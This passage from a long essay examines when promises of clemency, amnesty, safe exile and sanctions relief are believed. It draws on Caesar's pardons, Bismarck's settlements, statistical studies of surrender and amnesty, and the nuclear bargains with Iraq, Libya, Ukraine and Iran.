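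*Caesar's Leniency* (2021), a chapter in a history of Caesar's career, contains the first systematic collection of his pardons. It finds that many of his enemies accepted pardons and that none refused one he had actually offered. Cato, who killed himself, is the famous apparent exception. This is stronger evidence than a few striking stories, but it covers only people to whom Caesar made an offer, many of whom had already lost and had few alternatives.

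Some who accepted Caesar's mercy were also calculating who would win. A month or so after Corfinium, Cicero heard that Lentulus, whom Caesar had released there, was wondering what to do. Lentulus was moved by Caesar's kindness, but more by thoughts of the future. Cicero was sceptical of Caesar's larger promises. Balbus had written to him about peace, yet Caesar was besieging Pompey at Brundisium and building barriers across the harbour mouth. "Where is that peace", Cicero asked. People could trust Caesar to spare their lives and still doubt that he wanted a settlement, because a prisoner could check a promise of release within the hour, while a promise of peace depended on what Caesar would do after he had won.

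Many of those Caesar spared went back to fighting him. In March 44 BC a group of senators stabbed him to death. Two of their leaders, Brutus and Cassius, had fought for Pompey, and Caesar had pardoned them and made them praetors, who held the second-highest regular office in the state.

The game models can show when this risk is worth taking. In the earlier example, a surrender on agreed terms was worth 60 to the leader and a fight 50. Suppose a pardoned rival might return, and that beating him again would reduce the leader's payoff by 20. Pardoning him is then better than fighting if the chance of his return is below one half. If his return would leave the leader with nothing, the chance has to be below one in six. Caesar could probably take the first kind of risk, since he beat his returning enemies. After the war he faced the second kind, and according to Plutarch he refused a bodyguard.

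Historians disagree about why men Caesar had pardoned turned on him. The Dickinson College Commentaries describe sparing a defeated enemy's life as the most extreme way of putting someone under an obligation, and many modern scholars think that proud senators resented owing Caesar their lives. *Caesar's Leniency* rejects this reading because Romans admired clemency as a republican virtue, and the men who returned to the fight do not seem to have felt much bound by gratitude. *Beware the Ides of March*, an essay on the assassination, points instead to the offices Caesar gave his former enemies, who kept their titles while his close associates increasingly made the important decisions. On that view, Caesar kept his promise of clemency, but the share of power that came with it turned out to be worth little.

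Harsher treatment of Pompey's supporters would have removed Brutus and Cassius, but not Decimus Brutus and Trebonius, who had been Caesar's own officers and also joined the conspiracy. Caesar's murder shows that clemency leaves dangerous people alive. But executions would have made other enemies and perhaps prolonged the war, so the murder doesn't show that he would have been safer without clemency.

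Cicero warned Brutus, who was by then sparing his own defeated enemies, that clemency would mean never being without civil wars, much as Cleon had warned the Athenians that leniency would encourage revolts. In a letter translated under the title *Trying to Deter the Criminals Among Us*, Cicero argued that this war was different because Rome had kept some kind of constitution after earlier civil wars, whichever side won, but would have none if his side lost this one. This is a last-period argument from the other direction, since a government that expects its next defeat to be final has less reason to spare enemies who could bring it about.

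### Bismarck's terms in 1866 and 1871

After Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz on 3 July 1866, the Prussian king and his generals wanted to continue the war, but the prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to stop. In his *Memoirs* (1906), Bismarck says that no one else in the council of war agreed with him, that he left the room and wept, and that he then prepared to resign if the war continued. He told the king that if Prussia injured Austria badly, Austria would want revenge and would ally itself with France and every other opponent of Prussia. With only light injuries, it might become a friend again. When the king wanted to take territory to punish Austria as the chief culprit, Bismarck replied that their task was to pursue a policy, not to sit in judgment.

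Bismarck prevailed, and the preliminary peace signed at Nikolsburg on 26 July took no land from Austria for Prussia. But according to *Preliminary Peace of Nikolsburg*, from German History in Documents and Images, it dissolved the German Confederation and forced Austria out of German affairs. These terms ended the war early and were meant to shape what Austria did afterwards. Prussia had not promised them in advance to encourage surrender, as a pirate did when offering quarter.

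Austria stayed neutral when Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870, and in 1879 it became Germany's ally. In 1871 the new German Empire annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France and demanded five billion francs. France never accepted the loss, and by 1894 it had an alliance with Russia. Bismarck had spared Austria and taken land from France, and both countries behaved much as one would expect from his argument at Nikolsburg.

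The difference between how Austria and France responded may not be due only to the peace terms they received. Austria had other reasons for staying out of the war in 1870, including fear of Russia and the speed of the German victories. France had lost its position as the leading power on the continent, and might have wanted revenge even if it had kept Alsace. Bismarck argued during the war that France would not forgive its defeat on any terms, so Germany might as well take the fortresses of Strasbourg and Metz. If he was right, leniency would have gained him nothing in 1871. We can't test this, because there was no comparable war after which France received lenient terms.

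Bismarck had other motives in 1866 besides a wish for friendship. On his way to see the king he learned that cholera had left barely half the men in some units fit for service, and he feared that a campaign in Hungary would make the epidemic much worse. France was also threatening to intervene. According to a biography reproduced by Reading Hall, Napoleon III announced within two days of Königgrätz that Austria had asked him to mediate, at a time when western Germany was almost undefended. Bismarck wrote his memoirs long afterwards, when Austria was an ally and the peace of 1866 looked far-sighted, so he had reason to stress the argument about revenge more than he may have done at the time.

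Prussia treated weaker opponents much more harshly. Bismarck told the king that he did not want a Germany full of "mutilated territories", whose rulers might seek foreign help to recover their lost land. Prussia then annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt whole, leaving their rulers no territory from which to attempt a recovery. By this reasoning, it is safest for a victor to annex a defeated rival entirely, unless the rival will still be able to hurt the victor, in which case it is worth sparing.

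Cebul and colleagues use Bismarck's treatment of Austria as an example of a reputation for restraint. Such cases are easy to pick in hindsight, because everyone knows which settlements lasted. A fair sample would also include generous settlements that the losers soon overturned and harsh ones that held, such as Sulla's, which Caesar acknowledged as an exception to his rule.

Bismarck spared Austria at Nikolsburg in 1866 partly to keep it from joining France in a later war against Prussia, so his leniency there was poor evidence that he would show France restraint. In July 1870 he shortened a telegram about the king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and released it to the newspapers and Prussia's embassies. By his own account, he expected it to act on France like "a red rag upon the Gallic bull". He thought war was unavoidable and wanted France to be the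 one to attack.

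## Statistical studies of surrender, compliance and amnesty

Researchers who collect data on every battle, military threat or amnesty of a given kind can include forgotten cases as well as famous ones such as Bismarck's peace settlements, but their data rarely show what anyone believed. A battle record may list how many soldiers surrendered but not what they had heard about the enemy's prison camps. Most of these studies therefore use something observable as a proxy for belief, such as the enemy's form of government or its distance from the target.

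### Soldiers and their captors

Soldiers who surrender have to trust the enemy with their lives. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in 1997 that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect democracies to treat prisoners well. If so, a democratic army's reputation makes its enemies more willing to surrender, much as Diodotus thought Athens would gain from early surrenders. Surrender rates in the First World War also fit the idea that soldiers surrender most readily when they expect humane treatment and a short captivity.

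Geoffrey Wallace, who compiled data on wars between states from 1898 to 2003, found in 2012 that democracies abused prisoners less than other states did, and that abuse was more common in wars of attrition and wars over territory. James Morrow's 2007 study of the laws of war in the twentieth century found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, and that when both sides had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. A captor whose own soldiers are in enemy camps has a reason to feed its prisoners, whatever its character, but it loses that reason once it has freed its own men.

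These patterns also make it hard to show that good treatment causes surrender. Democracies may pick wars they expect to win, so their opponents are more often in a hopeless position and might have surrendered to anyone. A long war of attrition can make both soldiers less willing to surrender and captors more cruel. Refusing to surrender may also cause bad treatment, because troops who have lost friends to a garrison's last stand are more likely to kill the survivors.

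The end of the Second World War in Europe offers a cleaner comparison, because the German army faced two possible captors at once. Many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans and British instead of the Soviets, and the last German government delayed a general surrender to give them time. Fear of Soviet captivity probably explains this preference, since Germany was losing on both fronts and hopelessness therefore cannot. Much of that fear came from what Germany had done to Soviet prisoners and civilians.

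This is good evidence that expected treatment affects whom soldiers surrender to, but weaker evidence about whether they surrender at all, since these men had few other options. German commanders had earlier complained that an order to shoot captured Soviet political officers stiffened resistance, and Hitler suspended it in May 1942.

Soldiers may also pay more attention to one another than to the enemy. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End*, studied conventional battles in all wars between states from 1939 to 2011 and found that soldiers were much more likely to surrender if other soldiers had recently done so, even after accounting for military effectiveness and expected losses. A country's form of government and its treaties seldom change between battles, so they cannot explain why units of the same army behave so differently.

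Lehmann and Zhukov explain the pattern as a collective action problem. A soldier benefits from fighting only if enough of his comrades fight too. Suppose holding the line is worth 10 to him, fighting is worth minus 6 whether or not the line holds, and surrender is worth minus 1. He should fight only if he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that enough of the others will. News that other units have surrendered lowers his estimate. If it falls below 50 per cent, he surrenders too, and news of that surrender lowers the estimates of soldiers in the next unit.

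The enemy's conduct still matters in this account, because a soldier who surrenders may face harsh treatment in captivity as well as punishment by his own commanders. If he expected captors to starve and beat him, he might put the harm of surrender at 4, and he would fight even if he saw only a 20 per cent chance that his comrades would hold. Expecting good treatment would therefore lead a soldier who puts that chance at 40 per cent to surrender, but one who puts it at 80 per cent would fight either way.

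When one surrender follows another, the later soldiers may have learned that their army is collapsing, that the enemy spares prisoners, or both. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare surrenders that ended in decent captivity with surrenders that ended in a massacre. If soldiers were learning only that their army was collapsing, more surrenders would follow in both cases.

Lehmann and Zhukov expect few mass surrenders where there is no recent precedent. A leader promising mercy may therefore find the first rival the hardest to persuade. Later rivals may yield partly because they have lost potential allies.

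### States facing a demand

Governments usually have more time than soldiers to consider what will happen after they yield. In 2016, Sechser used data on military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to test his game model of why weak states resist strong ones. According to Cebul and colleagues, he found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had a history of aggression towards them, or could project its military power. Each of these traits makes further demands more likely.

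Sechser acknowledged that his data could not prove that doubts about assurances caused the resistance. Some of the same conditions should make a threat more believable, since a neighbour with a large army can easily carry one out. That alone should make targets give in more often. They resisted more, so whatever pushed them to resist must have outweighed the greater danger.

Fear of the next demand need not be the explanation, however. Neighbours often quarrel over land that both value highly, and a state that has been attacked before may have built stronger defences or may refuse out of hatred. Cebul and colleagues also report an argument that others can learn little about a very powerful state's determination from its threats, because it can carry them out so easily.

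The closest thing in these results to a poor reputation for restraint is the challenger's history of aggression towards the target. But here the target remembers how the challenger treated it, whereas Cebul and colleagues' survey experiment looked at how the challenger had treated someone else.

Case studies can sometimes give better evidence of what a government believed. Scott Wolford, whom Cebul and colleagues cite, argues that Germany resumed submarine attacks on American ships in 1917 because its leaders thought the United States would enter the war anyway, to protect its loans to Britain and France. If they were right, restraint would have gained Germany little. This explanation doesn't require Germany to have sought a reputation for toughness, so it fits Cebul and colleagues' account of resistance better than Sechser's.

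### Rulers offered a safe exile

A ruler losing a civil war may be able to end it by leaving the country, if someone offers refuge and the ruler believes the offer will last. Exile used to be fairly safe. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls it a "golden parachute" and cites Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who went to Hawaii; Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti, who went to the French Riviera; and Idi Amin of Uganda, who settled in Saudi Arabia.

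In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, on a Spanish warrant. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a leader for international crimes. Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* treats the arrest as a sudden change in what other leaders could expect. It should have frightened leaders who had presided over atrocities far more than other leaders.

Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2018) compares how often leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile with how often other leaders did. In the earlier period, the rates were virtually the same. In the later period, leaders who had presided over atrocities were only about one-sixth as likely as the others to flee abroad.

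This is unusually strong evidence that the credibility of a promise affects whether people accept it. Rulers who commit atrocities may be more stubborn or have angrier enemies, but that was also true before 1998, when the two groups left at the same rate, so those differences can't easily explain the later gap. In terms of the yielding threshold, a host country may offer the same exile as before, but the ruler now sees less chance of being allowed to stay.

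Other changes could have contributed if they affected the two groups differently. For instance, the Cold War had ended a few years earlier, and a superpower that no longer needed a brutal client might have stopped arranging a refuge for him. The study also concerns a promise made by a third party, the host government. A ruler who trusts that government may still fear a foreign judge, or a successor government that wants better relations with the ruler's victims. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, and Nigeria gave him up for trial three years later.

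Leaders who cannot leave safely may keep fighting even when they are likely to lose. Krcmaric expected this to lengthen wars, but he also expected rulers to commit fewer atrocities once they knew that atrocities would prevent them from escaping. In *The Justice Dilemma*, he argues that international justice has had both effects. Cleon and Diodotus disagreed about a similar trade-off.

The threat of prosecution has one advantage over the massacre Cleon wanted, because it depends on what each leader has done. A ruler who avoids atrocities can still retire abroad.

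### Amnesties for rebels

Governments make a similar offer to rebels through amnesties, which protect people from prosecution. Many wars continue or restart after an amnesty. *Deals with the Devil* (Dancy 2018) analysed all amnesties connected with internal wars since 1946, using statistical models that try to account for governments choosing when to grant them. It found that only amnesties passed after the fighting had ended helped to resolve the conflict, and that these were more effective as part of a peace agreement. Amnesties that gave immunity for serious rights violations had no observable effect on peace.

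The finding about timing may not count against the idea that offers of mercy persuade people to stop fighting, because governments often promise an amnesty long before they pass the law. Nicaragua's general amnesty of 1990 carried out an agreement that the Sandinista leadership and the Contra rebels had reached in 1988. If rebels stop fighting because they expect an amnesty, a dataset that uses the date of the law will show the amnesty coming after the war ended. An amnesty issued during a war, however, may be a unilateral announcement by a government still trying to kill the people it is addressing.

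Dancy's results are consistent with the view that rebels want amnesty as part of a wider bargain. The results do not show that the bargain makes the amnesty more believable, because the wars that end in a peace agreement may be the ones where both sides were already tired of fighting.

In a 2020 study of conflicts between governments and rebel groups from 1975 to 2011, Lesley-Ann Daniels found that amnesties had their strongest effect by reducing commitment problems. She had expected them to work mainly as an incentive to stop fighting. A pardon is a benefit of peace, but it also removes one way a government could punish rebels after they disarm.

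Daniels also found that amnesties could give the government a military advantage as well as lead to negotiated settlements. For example, individual fighters could accept the offer and leave the others weaker, much as the leader in the earlier game divided two allied rivals. If rebel commanders see an amnesty as a way to break up their forces, they have reason to stop their followers from accepting it, even if the government would keep its word.

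Dancy's finding about serious violations is hard to reconcile with Krcmaric's work on exile. If leaders who have committed atrocities keep fighting because they fear prosecution, immunity should help persuade them to stop. They may not believe the immunity will protect them. A government can order its own courts not to prosecute but cannot bind foreign ones, and Chile's amnesty law did not prevent Pinochet's arrest in London. Another possible explanation is that governments grant the widest immunity in the worst wars, where peace is least likely with or without it.

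A third possibility is that the data contain too few such cases to show a modest effect. Amnesties range from unconditional pardons to limited ones that carry penalties. Mallinder (2018) found that only 22 per cent of the amnesties in another dataset granted immunity for international crimes such as genocide and war crimes.

Broad amnesties may also do harm later. A commentary from FriEnt, a German network on peace and development, argues that blanket amnesties lead future rebels to expect no punishment for extreme violence, and that fighters who expect another amnesty have less reason to stay at peace. It recommends amnesty for people who took up arms against the state but not for those who committed atrocities. Most rebels could then surrender without being prosecuted, but the commanders who decide whether to continue the war would often be excluded.

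### When governments concede to separatists

Barbara Walter's research on separatist movements, published mainly between 2006 and 2009, provides the best statistical support for Cleon's argument. She found that governments were less willing to grant autonomy or independence to one ethnic group when many others might later make similar demands, and that groups were more likely to challenge a government that had already conceded to someone else. She argues that governments fight the first separatists, even when fighting does them great harm, to discourage the rest.

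This is also some of the best evidence that one rival learns from how another is treated, because the later groups risked war based on what they inferred. If they can infer that a government is weak from a concession, they can presumably infer whether it keeps its promises from its conduct after a surrender. But a 2013 study by Erika Forsberg found no evidence that territorial concessions to one group set off new separatist conflicts.

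A government that concedes to rebels, for example by granting them autonomy, rewards them for having challenged it, whereas one that spares rebels who lay down their arms rewards them for stopping. Athens would have conceded if it had let Mytilene leave its alliance, but Diodotus asked it only to spare people who had surrendered.

The two policies can still have some of the same effect, because anyone thinking of rebelling will consider how the government treats those who fail. Suppose a rebellion has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success is worth 100 to the rebels. The table shows what they would lose if defeated.

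| Government's policy towards defeated rebels | Loss to rebels if defeated | Expected value of rebelling |
|---|---|---|
| Execute them | 50 | −20 |
| Spare them but take their land | 30 | −4 |
| Pardon them completely | 10 | +12 |

A complete pardon would make rebellion worthwhile. Taking the rebels' land would deter them. If they rebelled anyway, they would still have a reason to surrender once defeat was certain, because they would lose 30 by surrendering instead of 50 by fighting on. A government that gave every rebel group autonomy worth 40 would make rebellion attractive no matter how it treated the rebels it defeated.

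The middle policy resembles Athens's treatment of the Mytilenians it spared, and it does not always deter rebellion. If the chance of success rose to 30 per cent, the rebels could expect to gain 9 even though defeat would cost them their land. A government can therefore show more mercy and still deter its rivals when they have little chance of winning.

Walter's findings are thus compatible with those on amnesty, but nobody has shown that this distinction explains the difference between them. Peace agreements often give rebels both autonomy and amnesty in return for disarming. A neighbouring group that sees such an agreement could conclude that rebellion wins concessions, that surrender is safe, or both. To separate these lessons, researchers would need enough cases in which a government offered autonomy or amnesty but not both.

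### Selection effects and a better test

Leaders do not make threats and promises at random. A rival that is ready to yield may do so before anyone makes a formal offer, so the cases on record contain a disproportionate share of stubborn rivals. Cebul and colleagues cite a study by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin that found no complete success among 15 prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy. A dispute is more likely to become prominent if the target refuses to give in.

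Selection can make a useful promise look harmful. Suppose that 50 of 100 wars are easy to end and 50 are hard, and that governments grant an amnesty in 50 of the 100. Suppose also that an amnesty raises the chance of peace by 10 percentage points in both kinds of war.

| | Wars with an amnesty | Share that end | Wars without an amnesty | Share that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to end | 10 | 70% | 40 | 60% |
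| Hard to end | 40 | 20% | 10 | 10% |
| All | 50 | 30% | 50 | 50% |

Amnesties appear to reduce the chance of peace by 20 percentage points because governments granted most of them in wars that were harder to end. Dancy's models are designed to correct for this kind of error, but how well they do so depends on how well the researcher can identify what made some wars harder to end.

The same difficulty affects *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford thesis based on more than 124,000 archival documents. It covers every verbal threat and military mobilisation that American presidents have used since 1970 to try to change another state's behaviour. Beyond some point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the target would give in, and the results also cast doubt on theories about reputation and assurances. These findings are a problem for the idea that promises can be made believable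 by making them costly. But presidents may turn to costlier signals only after less costly ones have failed, when the remaining targets are the most determined.

A better test would compare rivals who saw earlier rivals treated differently for reasons unrelated to anyone's strength or intentions. Accidents sometimes create such differences. If a contrary wind had delayed the second galley carrying the reprieve to Mytilene, other cities would have seen Athens commit a massacre, even though its interests and policies were the same. With enough such accidents, researchers could measure how the treatment of one city affected the decisions of the next.

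*Honor and War* (2016) studies concern for reputation by comparing American presidents raised in the South with other presidents. A third of presidents grew up in the South, where a culture of honour puts more weight on a reputation for toughness. Disputes under Southern-raised presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force and three times as likely to end in an American victory. The study concerns resolve, but a similar comparison could be made between leaders or commanders who differ in how strictly they keep their word for reasons unrelated to the rival they face.

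Researchers would also need evidence, such as intercepted letters or interrogations, that later rivals had heard how earlier ones fared and believed what they heard. The comparison would have to include rivals who received no promise.

Even this would not show how a leader behaves once nobody can stop it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state's cooperation while constrained may not reveal what it will do when the constraints are gone. A dataset would have to follow leaders after they no longer needed others' trust, and few wars have left the winner that free.

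## Promises to states pressed to give up nuclear programmes

A government that gives up a nuclear weapons programme loses a possible defence against the states that pressed it to disarm. It has to judge whether they will keep their promises, much as a city did before opening its gates to an army. Historians know what leaders told their advisers during a few of these decisions. The datasets on surrenders and threats rarely include such evidence.

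### The assurance dilemma

Pauly attributes many of the failed threats by strong states to the assurance dilemma, the difficulty of making a believable threat against a state while also convincing it that it won't be punished if it complies. Greater power is one cause of this dilemma, as in the survey experiment on China and the Senkaku Islands.

A government can also lose control of the punishment it has threatened. To make sanctions hurt, it recruits allies and persuades its legislature to pass laws, and it may then need their consent to lift the sanctions. In 1757 the French lost control of their allies after the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in North America, surrendered on agreed terms. France's Native allies had fought for plunder and felt cheated of it, so they attacked the garrison as it withdrew.

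Pauly finds three ways a coercer can make its assurances more believable. It can separate its demands and attach a different punishment to each, so that the target avoids each punishment by meeting the demand tied to it. It can exclude "spoilers" from the bargaining, meaning people or states that might punish the target even if it complies. It can also show the target how much it already knows, so that the target has less reason to fear that confessing will provoke new threats. A government that only wanted an excuse for war would have little reason to do these things.

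In South Africa's case, the demands were not separate. Its leaders thought giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because other governments were also punishing them for apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, but Pauly attributes this to its leaders' refusal to hand them to a Black-majority government.

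The main rival explanation is that threats fail when targets think the threats are bluffs or think they can bear the punishment. Pauly compares the two explanations by following South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran over time. He rates how far leaders believed the threats and the assurances at points when their government reconsidered its nuclear policy. If threats were enough, concessions should follow when threats become more believable, but if Pauly is right, leaders should concede only once they also believe the assurances.

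Comparing a government with itself removes many differences between countries, but Pauly knew how each case had ended when he rated it, and he developed the theory partly from the same cases. The cases are therefore better for showing how the theory works than for testing it independently. His doctoral thesis, *Stop or i'll shoot, comply and I won't* (Pauly, 2019), had already covered South Africa, Libya and Iran. In it he argued that making threats more credible does not always make assurances less credible, or the reverse. His third method of reassurance in the thesis was to make concessions less visible, for instance by letting the target deny them, but in the book he replaced it with sharing knowledge.

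Coercion over nuclear programmes has worked unusually often. Pauly counts 21 attempts since the Second World War, of which 15 won some concession, and partly credits inventive assurances. But he includes temporary concessions. Four of the 15 successes involved governments that relied on American protection (West Germany and South Korea once each, and Taiwan twice), and three involved the newly independent states of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. These governments had other reasons to accept American terms.

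### What Saddam Hussein expected

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council kept sanctions on Iraq and tied them to its disarmament. Saddam Hussein secretly destroyed his remaining chemical and biological weapons, along with many of the records. He hoped inspections would be short and admitted only what he thought the inspectors already knew. He recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003.

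In August 1991 Saddam Hussein told advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had not received even "a piece of bread" in exchange. Over the next few years he kept hoping for sanctions relief but did not get it. In 1994 he moved troops towards Kuwait to try to get the sanctions lifted, then backed down.

Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had helped run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraqi officials assumed that Kamil would tell the inspectors everything, so they worked out what he knew and released hidden documents about it. This fits Pauly's argument that a target confesses more readily when the other side already has the information. It also shows why Iraq had been afraid to confess, since a later review by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found that the disclosures strengthened the Western belief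 that Iraq was a successful deceiver.

American officials confirmed Saddam's doubts about sanctions. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Shortly before the inspectors left that December, he assured colleagues that no hidden weapons remained, "not even one screw". He thought bombing was likely, and American and British aircraft then attacked Iraq for four days.

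The recordings are strong evidence because Saddam was speaking privately to subordinates and had less reason to invent a grievance than in a public speech. They count against the idea that he defied the United States because he thought its threats were empty. But by 1998 the United States was no longer offering him a promise, because it wanted him removed from power. Even a sincere earlier offer might have failed, because Iraq had destroyed records that could have proved its compliance.

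Saddam let inspectors back in late in 2002, as an invasion became more likely. Pauly counts this against his own theory, because Saddam conceded without any believable assurance. When a threat is severe enough, a target may accept very poor odds. Saddam's odds were worse than he could have known, since in March 2003 George W. Bush publicly demanded that he leave the country but said in private that American forces would enter Iraq even if he did.

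### Libya's bargain and its end

Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, began trying to get a nuclear weapon in about 1970. He later faced punishment for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered an end to UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing. American sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects the following year but kept its nuclear programme.

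Pauly's ratings for the next few years are his best evidence against a theory based on threats alone:

| Date | Belief in American threats | Belief in American assurances | Nuclear concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | High | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | High | Yes |

The attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq made American threats more believable. But in late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Early in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence about a deal. According to Seif, his father suspected a trap in which he would give up his only deterrent and get nothing in return.

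American and British officials kept the talks secret from opponents of a deal, including Israel, which might have attacked Libya's facilities, and John Bolton, a hawkish official in the State Department. In October 2003 they removed centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya, but told only the Libyans what they had found. Seif said this discretion persuaded his father that they were not looking for a pretext for war. Libya then admitted foreign experts. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the programme with its Libyan head, and they confessed to much more.

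The Libyans had already handed over their designs for a nuclear warhead when American troops captured Saddam on 13 December, though Bush's supporters later argued that the capture had frightened Qaddafi into giving way. Qaddafi in fact hesitated after the capture and asked for assurances that he would not be next. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke to him by telephone for half an hour, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would disarm.

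The sequence suggests that fear alone was not enough, but it does not show how much the assurances added. Threats were also at their strongest in December 2003, and nine months is not a long time to negotiate away a nuclear programme, even for a government that has already decided to give it up. Few Libyan records are available, and much of the evidence that reassurance worked comes from the people who gave the assurances, or from Seif, who was presenting his father's choice to foreign journalists.

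The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004, and in 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other. In March 2011, during an uprising against Qaddafi, American, British and other aircraft began bombing his forces. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians, but the campaign helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October.

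Pauly treats this as a broken assurance. American officials could reply that they had never promised in writing to leave Qaddafi alone, and certainly not while he was threatening to massacre his own people. The dispute is about what the promise covered. Qaddafi wanted to stay in power, but the United States had promised better relations in return for disarmament. Such a promise doesn't settle whether the stronger side may attack over something else.

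Concern for reputation seems to have had little influence on the American decision. Pauly compared several participants' accounts of the White House meetings and found that none of the senior advisers appears to have mentioned the 2003 deal. A few junior staff warned that an attack might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The promise-keeping condition in the game models assumes that a leader weighs the loss of later rivals' trust, but most of the people making this decision do not seem to have considered it.

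### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow controlled their launch. Under American and Russian pressure, Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return, it received promises from Russia, the United States and Britain in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994.

The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They also promised not to use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allowed, and not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. Their promise to help Ukraine was much weaker than these promises to spare it. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek action by the Security Council, where each of them had a veto. If anyone questioned the commitments, they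 would consult one another. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for the commitment to defend treaty allies.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, more than 25 years after the last nuclear weapon left Ukrainian soil. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin found an excuse for breaking Russia's promise, although its wording was clear. He suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, as some Russian commentators claimed, it was a new state with which Russia had signed nothing.

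The United States and Britain sanctioned Russia and supplied Ukraine with weapons, but the Budapest Memorandum had not obliged them to do either, or to punish a breach in any other way. It therefore gave Ukraine little protection against Russia, which was both one of the promisers and the neighbour Ukraine had most reason to fear.

It is less clear that keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine. It would have had to gain control of them and then maintain them, while under pressure from Moscow and Washington. Still, on the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary in 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry cited it as a reason to reject any substitute for full membership of NATO, whose members promise to defend one another.

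### Iran's deal and the return of sanctions

Iran's 2015 agreement was far more detailed. Iran accepted inspections, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, far below the level needed for a weapon. In return, the United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted sanctions related to its nuclear programme.

Pauly finds all three of his methods in the negotiations with Iran. American officials left Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups out of the agreement, which barred them from restoring the nuclear sanctions under another name. The Obama administration accepted a law that let Congress review the agreement but in effect required two-thirds of both houses to block it. The United States also discouraged an Israeli attack, and the negotiators did not insist that Iran confess to past weapons research that they already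 knew about.

Secret talks between Iran and the United States began in the summer of 2012, just as the danger of an Israeli strike was receding. Pauly finds this timing hard to explain by threats alone. But other pressure was rising. Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, Iran's economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014, and the United States was improving a bomb that could reach deeply buried facilities. Iran was also allowed to keep some enrichment, and these better terms could have persuaded it to accept the deal even if it trusted the United States no more than before.

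Iran's leaders knew that the American promise might not last. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". According to Colin Kahl, an adviser in the Obama administration, the Iranians believed that other countries would restrain the United States, and that it would be isolated if it broke its word.

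In May 2018 Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran to be within the deal's main limits. European governments wanted to keep the agreement but could not make their companies trade with Iran. The United States threatened to punish foreign firms that did, and most valued their American business more. This was the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, because Iran had made its bargain with one president and depended on his successor to keep it.

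From 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In talks with the Biden administration, it asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave the deal again. Joe Biden could not bind his successors, and even a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, might not have bound them. Iran's demand addressed the way the deal had failed, so it is better evidence that Iran had come to trust American promises less than a general complaint would be.

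Iran still negotiated with Trump when he returned to office, and indirect talks began in April 2025. On 13 June, two days before the next round, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a site at Isfahan. Whatever the American negotiators had intended, Iranian officials could now suspect that an offer of talks was cover for an attack.

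The agreement also had a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. By August 2025, Iran had long been enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure that month, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as unlawful, arguing among other things that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits.

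The snapback made Iran's promise more believable by threatening a penalty if Iran broke it. When the United States broke its side of the bargain, Iran could complain or resume enrichment, but it had no comparable way to penalise Washington automatically. Resuming enrichment exposed Iran to the snapback and helped to provoke the attacks.

### Did later governments cite earlier betrayals?

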